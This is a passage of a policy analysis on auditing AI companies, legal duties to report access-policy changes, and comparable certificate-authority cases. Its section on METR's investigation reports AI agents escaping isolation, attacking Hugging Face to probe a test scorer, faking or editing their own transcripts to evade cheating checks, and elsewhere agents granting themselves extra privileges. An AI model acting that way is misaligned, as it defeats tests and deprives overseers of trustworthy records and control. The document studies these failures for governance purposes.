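Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and what to publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

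The later terms are better than those demands. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier still need permission to publish.

Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

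Suppose that, under the same terms, the hypothetical company's administrator tells an evaluator about the exception over lunch. She can't publish what he said, and the company may decline to confirm it. If she can look up the entry in an append-only log, she can establish the fact without the company's confirmation. The company could still redact the details, but it would have a harder time claiming that the conversation was a misunderstanding.

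The administrator also has to be willing to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, quotes one of them as saying former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says the three broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Whoever is right, an employee who has heard about the case may hesitate to tell an evaluator about the chief executive's order. Sending log entries to evaluators automatically would avoid the problem, since no employee would have to decide to pass on each one.

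### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

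1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways
2. give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
4. have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive reports from both the internal and external reviewers.

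The board committee could help with the exception, because an auditor who found it would have someone to tell besides the chief executive. But the auditor may never look for it. The controls in the first commitment concern what models can do and how they behave, and none of the four mentions which employees may use a model without its safeguards. A company could include access rules among its controls, and the auditor would then check whether they operate as the company intended. If the company intends to let the head of security approve exceptions, the auditor would face the same difficulty as the SOC 2 auditor.

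Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet to develop standards and acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops. Until then, a company could claim to have kept the third commitment whether it hired a team for three years or a consultant for three weeks.

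### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what outsiders can learn from a developer's internal records and how much that depends on which records they receive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study the agents' behaviour.

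Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

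Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal the answers.

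The agents also tampered with their own records. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they researched ways to fake, edit or delete them. One method made a transcript show a different command from the one the agent had run. Wijk and colleagues found this kind of spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. An append-only log wouldn't have prevented this, just as it wouldn't stop an administrator from recording the exception as a routine renewal.

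OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. They returned a week later with questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and again in mid-August, when OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts to fill gaps they had noted. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days. They learned some of the most important facts about how the agents organised themselves only on the last day. If OpenAI had refused the extra visits, the researchers would have had to publish a worse account, perhaps without realising how much worse it was.

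Even the fuller data lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity. The transcripts were also so long that the researchers had to have AI read much of them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They didn't catch it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was often "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

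The researchers' scope excluded some of the most important questions, including how the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure and how OpenAI responded to the incident. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued that the compromise of OpenAI's systems was probably more important than the part his colleague had helped to study. OpenAI published its own report on the whole two-month episode without showing it to the researchers beforehand or asking them to confirm it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

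OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the METR report. The researchers say that, apart from redactions the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is valuable, but it was missing from a separate exercise that summer, in which METR and Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has fixed, but they haven't verified the fixes.

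According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead future investigations, or at least review them, and to have more access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The same article describes an earlier METR report that documented 44 incidents at major developers, some of which involved agents giving themselves greater privileges. This gives evaluators another reason to ask for access-change records, since agents as well as executives can loosen the rules.

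### Depending on the company under review

A company that pays its evaluator can also decline to hire it again. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture looks like a poor choice, even if Faculty's staff do excellent work.

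Brundage and colleagues agree that payment shouldn't depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. They want progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 the money would have to come from someone other than the company. They also suggest that lead auditors own no shares in the company, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. AI auditors would find it hard to stay below that threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

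METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donors. METR's *Updates* mentions commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. But METR still needs developers to give it access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". While drafting their report, they were aware that a harsh one might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and it counts in their favor that the report includes plenty that is embarrassing for OpenAI. Still, readers can't tell what a researcher who didn't depend on developers for access would have written.

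People who run conventional audits see a different gap, the lack of rules for the auditors themselves. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments, argues that evaluators who helped design a company's controls shouldn't judge them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of assessors' work. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also wants rules for the accord's auditors. The summary of his commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), acknowledges that the industry would benefit, since a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors. Strict qualifications could favour large accounting firms over small nonprofits that know far more about AI.

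Desai partly answers that concern herself. She says technical evaluators understand how models behave and auditors understand controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues would let specialists work as subcontractors under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. For the exception, the conventional auditor may well be more useful than the AI specialist, because she knows how to check a list of accounts. The specialist could tell her how much harm three people could do with the model.

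Developers reply that outsiders with deep access are themselves a security risk. This concern is reasonable, since an access log would be particularly useful to a spy. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, answers that outside reviewers already get access to nuclear systems and aircraft, whose makers also have secrets to protect. An evaluator could also read the log on a company device that stays in the building, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's code.

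If a company refuses without a good reason to show evaluators the log, Brundage and colleagues propose that they draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. An evaluator could then report that she asked who can run the newest model without safeguards and that the company wouldn't let her check. She needs a contract that lets her publish this, and she has to be willing to risk losing her access.

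## Legal duties to report a change

Evaluators inside a company learn of an access change only if the company shows them the log or an employee tells them. A law could instead require the company to report the change. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have adopted rules on disclosing changes to safety frameworks, and US securities rules require listed companies to disclose any waiver of their ethics code for a top executive. None of these rules would make the hypothetical company promptly report the chief executive's exception. An annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028 might reveal the exception a year or so later.

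### The parts of a reporting duty

Anyone drafting a reporting duty has to settle six things:

1. **Trigger:** which event the company must report. If only a change to a published document counts, a change made at the enforcement point goes unreported.
2. **Deadline:** how long the company has. Three people could do a lot with an unsafeguarded model in 30 days.
3. **Recipient:** who receives the report. The public, a regulator and an auditor can each do different things with it.
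4. **Required reasons:** what the company has to explain. "Temporary testing exception" is a reason of sorts, so the duty should also ask for the rule before and after the change.
5. **Confidentiality:** what the company may withhold, and from whom.
6. **Penalty:** what it costs the company to stay silent.

The trigger deserves the most attention, because a short deadline and a large fine are useless if the event never counts as reportable.

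### Change notices in four jurisdictions

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies its main duties to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

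The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The Illinois act has the same 30-day notice requirement and adds an audit.

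The EU's version is a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for signatories to attach a changelog to every update of their framework and send the update to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 |
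|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | material modification of the framework | material modification of the framework | any update of the framework | material modification of the framework |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | 5 business days after the company confirms the update | 30 days |
| Recipient | the public | the public | the AI Office | the public |
| Required reasons | a justification | a justification | how and why the framework changed, with a date and version number | a justification |
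| Confidentiality | company may redact secrets and security details, and must describe and justify the redactions | same as California | AI Office gets an unredacted copy | same as California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | none in the Code; the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
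| Start of the duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2028 |
| Layer the notice reaches | published framework | published framework, in more detail | framework, including any unpublished parts | published framework; the audit can go deeper |

The three states let the company decide which changes are material. DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification", and neither New York nor Illinois includes the phrase among its definitions. A company could therefore call a change a clarification and publish no justification. The EU avoids this problem by covering any update, but the public may see less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks only when this is needed to reduce risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

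California asks a company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. If New York's regulator enforces this wording, companies will have to move some of their internal written policy into the published framework, where a change would require a notice. For example, a company that had to publish the number of people who must approve a fine-tuning run could no longer cut that number from three to two without giving notice.

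However, all three states can fine a company for failing to comply with its own framework, so companies have a reason to promise as little as possible in their frameworks. The fines are also small. For a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is about 17 hours' revenue.

### Whether any of them would catch the exception

The exception did not change the hypothetical company's framework, so the company has nothing to publish in any of the three states or send to the AI Office.

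The exception may still violate the framework. If the framework promises that two people approve any use of an unreleased model without its safeguards, the company violates SB 53 as soon as the three people start work. SB 53 doesn't require a company to report its own violations, but it does forbid materially false statements about compliance. The company would therefore take a further risk if it later claimed to have followed the framework, although it could be penalized for that claim only if somebody discovered that it was false.

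Even the required description of weight security may not cover what happened. It concerns "unauthorized modification or transfer" of the weights by people inside or outside the company. The three people are running the model without modifying or transferring anything, and the chief executive has authorised them.

The states also require companies to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives a range of 2 to 15 days for serious incidents under the EU Code. In the state laws, access to a model's weights counts as an incident only if it is unauthorised and somebody dies or is injured. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.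 A company could therefore have to report an AI agent that gained extra privileges by deception, but would not have to report a chief executive who ordered the same privileges for friends.

Large developers must also send the states regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. This duty comes closest to the exception in subject matter, since it concerns what a company does with its models before release. But the company writes the assessment, so the summary won't cover what three people might do with an unsafeguarded model if nobody at the company assesses that risk.

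A provision of the EU Code might work better. Signatories must reassess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or their adherence to it. One example is a security measure that has become materially less effective. The assessment must list any instances of non-adherence, with the reasons. A conscientious compliance officer would put the exception on that list. However, the measure on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates and doesn't mention the assessment, so the list could stay in the company's files. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years, which would help a later investigation.

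Illinois's law has the best chance of exposing the exception. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's independent audit as unique among the three state laws. Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire a third party to check whether it has met the act's framework and transparency requirements, which include following its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the company may require them to be read on its premises and restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how the company empowers the senior staff responsible for those controls.

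An auditor with that mandate could reasonably ask who can run the newest model without its safeguards. She might still decide that three accounts are immaterial, or that the framework is too vague to say the exception violates it. Her findings might also not be published until 14 months after the order. If the chief executive gave the order in January 2028 and the auditor reported on that year in February 2029, the company would have until March 2029 to publish them.

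The published copy of the audit report may contain redactions. The act also gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report only "with redactions", so a regulator might learn that a deviation occurred without learning who benefited from it. However, the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports held by those two offices from freedom of information requests, which suggests that legislators expected the offices to hold some.

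An employee could tell the authorities sooner. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a violation to the attorney general, but defines them as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The administrator who typed in the three names may not be covered, in which case he would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

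### Anthropic's change of May 2025

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows what a notice about a framework can achieve. Version 2.2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates to 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard was supposed to stop. Anthropic had already excluded insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded "sophisticated insiders", a term that covered employees who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access to them.

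Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it was applying ASL-3 protections to the model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out the change almost immediately and objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it. Anthropic had described the change as minor, but Greenblatt doubted this because nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access, and he suspected it could be a large share of the technical staff.

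Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change. Protecting weights from engineers who work with them every day is very hard, and a company that can't do it yet should say so. The objection is mainly to the timing and the label. An outsider could raise that objection because Anthropic had published the new text, so the voluntary notice helped. But seeing what an apparently technical definition had removed required knowing the old version well.

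If SB 53 had already been in force, Anthropic would have had until 13 June, three weeks after it released the model, to publish the new version. If Anthropic considered the change minor, it could have argued that the change was immaterial and needed no justification. The EU's changelog rule would have required an explanation whether or not the change was material.

The new version changed the protection that Anthropic promised, but it gave no one new access. An engineer who could reach the weights on 13 May could still reach them on 15 May, and the settings may have been identical. The chief executive's exception, conversely, changes access but leaves the promise the same, so no one could detect it by reading the published policies.

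### Version 3.0

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced Anthropic's whole policy and dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning, familiar from arms races, is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. Critics can reply that a pledge was never worth much if it gives way under competition, when a company most needs it.

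This change was easy to notice because it rewrote a well-known policy, and journalists covered it the same month. Publication is a better way to alert outsiders to a large change of principle than to a new definition of "insider".

SB 53 was in force by then, but it isn't obvious that revising Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy triggers the law's notice requirement. Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law, so a change to the older policy requires statutory notice only if it also changes that document. OpenAI likewise has both a Frontier Governance Framework and a Preparedness Framework. Regulators should make companies say which document the law applies to, because otherwise a company could keep its stricter promises in the document it can change without statutory notice.

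### Waivers for senior executives

Securities law has a reporting duty that is much closer to the case of an access-policy exception, because it applies when a company's leaders set aside a rule for particular people. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, investigators learned that its board had set aside its code of conduct so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with the company. Congress responded with a provision in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the detailed rule.

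Listed US companies report major events on Form 8-K. Under Item 5.05, a company has four business days to disclose a waiver of its ethics code for its chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant. The disclosure must describe the waiver and give the officer's name and the date. The company can post this information on its website instead of filing the form, if it has told investors where to look. It must also disclose amendments to the relevant parts of the code, unless they are purely technical or administrative.

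The SEC also recognizes an "implicit waiver," which occurs when a company fails to act within a reasonable time after an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code. A similar rule for access policies would cover an exception that people kept using after it expired.

Item 5.05 wouldn't apply to the chief executive's order, because she waived an access rule for three employees and the item covers only waivers that benefit the top officers themselves. If she were one of the three, the company would have to report the waiver only if its ethics code contained the access rule, which it probably doesn't. A company could add the rule to its code, but lawyers would advise against it because the company might then have to announce within four business days that its chief executive could run an unreleased model without a second approver.

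### What "Placebo Ethics" found

In *Placebo Ethics* (2010), a *Virginia Law Review* article, Usha Rodrigues and Mike Stegemoller tested how well the rule worked. They couldn't observe undisclosed waivers directly, so they looked for situations that should often have needed one. Companies have to list their dealings with their own executives and directors, such as renting an office from the chief executive, in the annual proxy statement they send to shareholders. Such deals create conflicts of interest, which ethics codes are supposed to restrict. Rodrigues and Stegemoller compared these annual disclosures with the companies' codes and with the prompt disclosures of waivers.

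The companies disclosed many deals but hardly any waivers, partly because of how their codes are written. A code can prohibit conflicts of interest "unless the board approves", so a deal that the board approves complies with the code. The company then needs no waiver and has nothing to report within four days. Investors may learn of the deal only months later, from the proxy statement. Rodrigues and Stegemoller call this disclosure arbitrage, because companies choose the slower and less visible of two ways to disclose.

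A missing waiver doesn't prove that a company broke the rule, because some of the deals may have been harmless and properly approved. But this weakness in the method does little to defend the rule. Congress wanted investors to hear quickly when a board let an executive act despite a conflict of interest, and companies found a lawful way to avoid telling them.

The policy clause "the head of security may approve documented exceptions" could get the exception past a SOC 2 auditor. It would also let a company avoid reporting the exception under any law that required companies to report departures from their own policies, because an approved exception complies with the policy. A useful law therefore has to define which events companies must report.

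### What a stock-market listing adds

An AI company such as Anthropic is subject to Item 5.05 if it is listed in the US. The stock exchanges also have a stricter rule that only the board or a board committee can waive the ethics code for an executive officer. A chief executive therefore can't waive the code for herself, but she can still order an administrator to change an access setting.

A listed company must also follow the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on internal control over financial reporting, the processes that keep its accounts reliable. Management must assess these controls every year and publish its conclusion, and a large company's outside auditor gives a separate opinion on them. The chief executive and the finance chief personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime.

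A newly listed company can leave both management's assessment and the auditor's opinion out of its first annual report. If Anthropic listed in November 2026 and its financial year ended in December, its report for 2026 could omit them. They would first appear in the report for 2027, which would come out in early 2028. The executives' certifications start earlier, in a reduced form.

These audits examine access changes, often more strictly than SOC 2 audits do. If a company bills customers by the amount of text a model processes, its revenue depends on the system that counts that text. The auditor will want to know who can alter the system, who approved each change and whether one person can both write and install new code. An administrator who gave three people unapproved access to the billing records would create a control deficiency.

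Access to an unreleased model is a different matter, because the accounts could be correct even if anyone could use the model. The SEC's definition of internal control may provide one exception, because it includes preventing or promptly detecting the unauthorised acquisition, use or disposition of assets, where this could materially affect the financial statements. A leading AI company's weights are among its most valuable assets, and their theft could plausibly have such an effect, so an auditor might want to know who can copy them. But if three employees run the model on the chief executive's orders, management has authorised that use, and it is unlikely to affect the accounts.

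A stock market listing gives a company's leaders stronger reasons to be careful about what they sign, and it gets the company into the habit of documenting changes. But it doesn't mean investors are told when the company loosens the rules for its newest model.

### A duty limited to permission changes

A law could fill this gap without covering everything an AI company does. The duty might read:

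> A large developer must report any change that (a) removes an approval, a limit or a log that applied to a covered model, (b) lets another person or program copy or alter a covered model's weights, or run a version with reduced safeguards, or (c) extends an earlier change of either kind. Covered models are unreleased frontier models, the weights of released ones, and every copy or version made from either, under whatever name. The enforcement point must automatically notify an independent auditor and a non-executive director within one hour, and the developer must add its reasons within two business days. The notice must state the rule before and after the change, who asked for the change, who approved it, who gains access, and when it expires. The auditor must keep the notices secret, but every three months must tell the regulator how many arrived, how many exceptions outlasted their expiry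 dates, and which changes the auditor considers unjustified. A developer that fails to report a change, or misdescribes it, must pay 0.01% of its annual revenue for each day until it corrects the record.

The chief executive's order would trigger both (a) and (b). That afternoon, the auditor would get a notice that the second approver had been removed, however the ticket described the change, but she couldn't block the change. A developer with $500 million in revenue that hid the change for a year would owe about $18 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

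New York might be able to introduce something like this without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the office that administers it consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". Its examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office, and the list is expressly open-ended. A developer could argue in court that continuous reports on staff permissions go well beyond those examples, so a clear statute would be safer.

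**The notices would expose secrets.** A spy would find them as useful as the access log itself. This is a good reason not to publish them, and a fairly good reason not to store them at a state agency, which may be easier to hack than an AI company. The draft therefore leaves the details with an auditor, and the company could also publish a commitment to each notice. But this makes the regulator depend on the auditor's judgement. If she considers the "temporary testing exception" justified, the regulator will see only that the quarterly total has gone up by one. The regulator should at least be able to inspect individual notices at the company's offices.

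A duty to report all 400 changes would give several overworked officials more notices than they could handle, but the draft covers far fewer changes. Suppose that a company has 60 accounts that can run models without safeguards, that half of them change hands in a year, and that staff loosen a rule ten times. The auditor would receive 40 notices, fewer than one a week. With five such companies, the regulator would read 20 quarterly summaries a year instead of 2,000 separate entries. These numbers are invented, and a company that runs thousands of AI agents could produce many more notices if each agent counted as a program. It could reasonably report a group of identical agents once, as long as the notice gave their number and the company sent a new notice whenever that number rose.

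A company could also deliberately flood the auditor with notices, such as by removing and restoring an approval every day until she stopped reading. The enforcement point can sort the notices by effect so that she first sees changes that leave a model with fewer approvers than it had a month ago. The quarterly summary would also show any sudden rise in the total number of notices.

The objection to take most seriously after "Placebo Ethics" is that companies would relabel the changes to avoid reporting them. The draft tries to meet it by basing the notice on the settings themselves, not on the reason in the ticket. Exceptions are also reportable, even if a company's policy lets the head of security approve them.

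The company would have more success relabelling the model. It could copy the weights and call the copy a research tool, so the draft covers every version made from a covered model. But a company can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. If the smaller model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, it isn't a frontier model under the state laws, and lawyers could argue for years about whether the company had "made" it from the larger one. A legislature could name distillation in the definition, but it would probably have to amend it again when researchers found another method.

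## Cases in which a record exposed a change, or could have

No law yet requires an AI company to report a change like the chief executive's exception, so the best evidence on how such reports might work comes from other cases in which people got around a rule and left a record of it. Two of these cases involve website certificates, Symantec's and the ones for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 address. The third involves the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the fourth involves emails at OpenAI. The cases were chosen because they are well documented and contrast with one another, and they can't include changes that nobody discovered, so they don't show how often records expose changes.

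### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google hadn't asked for. A pre-certificate is the version of a certificate that an authority sends to the public logs before issuing the final one. Someone who holds a certificate for another company's website and the certificate's secret key can impersonate the site to anyone whose traffic they can intercept.

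The pre-certificate was in two sets of Certificate Transparency logs, one run by Google and the other by DigiCert, a rival authority. Chrome had required logging since January of that year, but only for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. Google found the entry and made it public within four days (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*).

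Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates that its staff had issued without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, writes that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the public logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. So outsiders with a partial public record found certificates that the company had missed in its own files. But the logs couldn't have revealed the full scale, because most types of certificate didn't have to be logged yet.

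Google found the certificate that Symantec's staff had issued for Google's own domain within days, but the staff had been issuing others like it for more than six years. *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list compiled by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, dates the practice to April 2009.

Symantec explained that some quality-assurance staff could use old tools to request test certificates that the team responsible for checking identities never reviewed. That team also skipped some of its checks when colleagues asked for test certificates. At the hypothetical company, "temporary testing exception" is a convenient label partly because testing is a plausible reason for a shortcut and people don't like to hold up a colleague's test.

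Symantec fired three employees. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and said that Chrome might otherwise show users a warning page. It also asked Symantec to explain why it had missed the certificates Google found, and to hire an outside auditor. One of the auditor's tasks was to check whether Symantec had reasonably protected its own audit logs from tampering. Google could make these demands because few customers would pay for a certificate that Chrome didn't accept.

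### Symantec's unread override logs

Symantec's next scandal involved a record much closer to an access log. Symantec let four partner companies approve and issue certificates in its name. Employees at one, CrossCert in South Korea, sometimes overrode compliance warnings in Symantec's issuing system. The system logged the overrides, but Mozilla found that Symantec had no process for reviewing those logs. CrossCert's improper certificates went back to 2010.

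The Symantec certificates came to light through a post on a public Mozilla forum on 19 January 2017, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). By then it was too late to find out much about the consequences. *The start of the end for Symantec cert trust on Google's Chrome* (2017), a blog post from that December, notes that nobody could confirm or rule out that anyone had used the certificates.

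Symantec relied on yearly audits to supervise its partners. One partner, CrossCert, narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until 2017. Another, Certsuperior, used an unlicensed auditor until 2016. Symantec blamed CrossCert's auditor for missing some of the problems, perhaps rightly, but Symantec could have seen from the audit reports that they didn't cover everything CrossCert could issue.

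The audits of Symantec itself were more informative. The reports for the year to November 2015 disclosed that unauthorised employees had been able to issue certificates and that staff had failed to review system logs. Mozilla received these reports and had the power to act on them, but did nothing for over a year. It later decided that it couldn't reasonably punish Symantec merely for having findings that Mozilla hadn't objected to at the time.

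Symantec first discovered the unauthorised access in September 2015 and fixed the last case in June 2016. It split its 2016 audit into two periods, and Mozilla suspected it did this so that the bad findings would apply to only part of the year. Anyone who hires an auditor to review access changes should probably set the reporting period in the contract.

In March 2017, Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team proposed gradually withdrawing trust from all of Symantec's existing certificates. CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017) reports his claim that Symantec had improperly issued at least 30,000 of them, and Symantec's strong objection. Mozilla lists 127 confirmed cases at CrossCert. Google's figure is higher because it apparently counted every certificate whose checks nobody could vouch for, and Symantec's four partners had issued a little over 30,000 certificates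 between them.

CrossCert's records help explain why someone might count every certificate that the company couldn't show to be proper. The company was supposed to telephone customers to verify their identity, but its notes of the calls were incomplete for a number of certificates, so nobody could tell whether it had done the checks properly. An AI company with gaps in its access log would have the same argument with its auditor. The company would count only the few changes that the auditor had shown to be improper, while the auditor would count all those that the company couldn't show to be proper.

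By the end of July 2017, Google and others had agreed on a plan, and Symantec then announced that it would sell its certificate business to DigiCert. Under the plan, in April 2018 Chrome would stop accepting Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016, the date from which Google had required Symantec to log every certificate it issued. Chrome would reject nearly all the rest in October 2018, and Mozilla planned a similar schedule for Firefox.

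The full sanction was therefore due 21 months after the forum post and three years after the google.com certificate. Much of the delay was to give Symantec's customers, who had done nothing wrong, time to replace their certificates. If Google had imposed the sanction immediately, visitors to a large number of websites would have seen error pages.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up where websites are. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for that address without permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that an attacker with one of these certificates and its secret key could have impersonated the service, but only to devices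 that trusted Fina and whose traffic the attacker could intercept. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had done so.

Fina said someone had entered the wrong addresses while it was testing its systems. It also said it had kept the secret keys in its own environment and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

All 12 certificates were in public logs, partly by luck. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the software that uses lookup services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked with that software.

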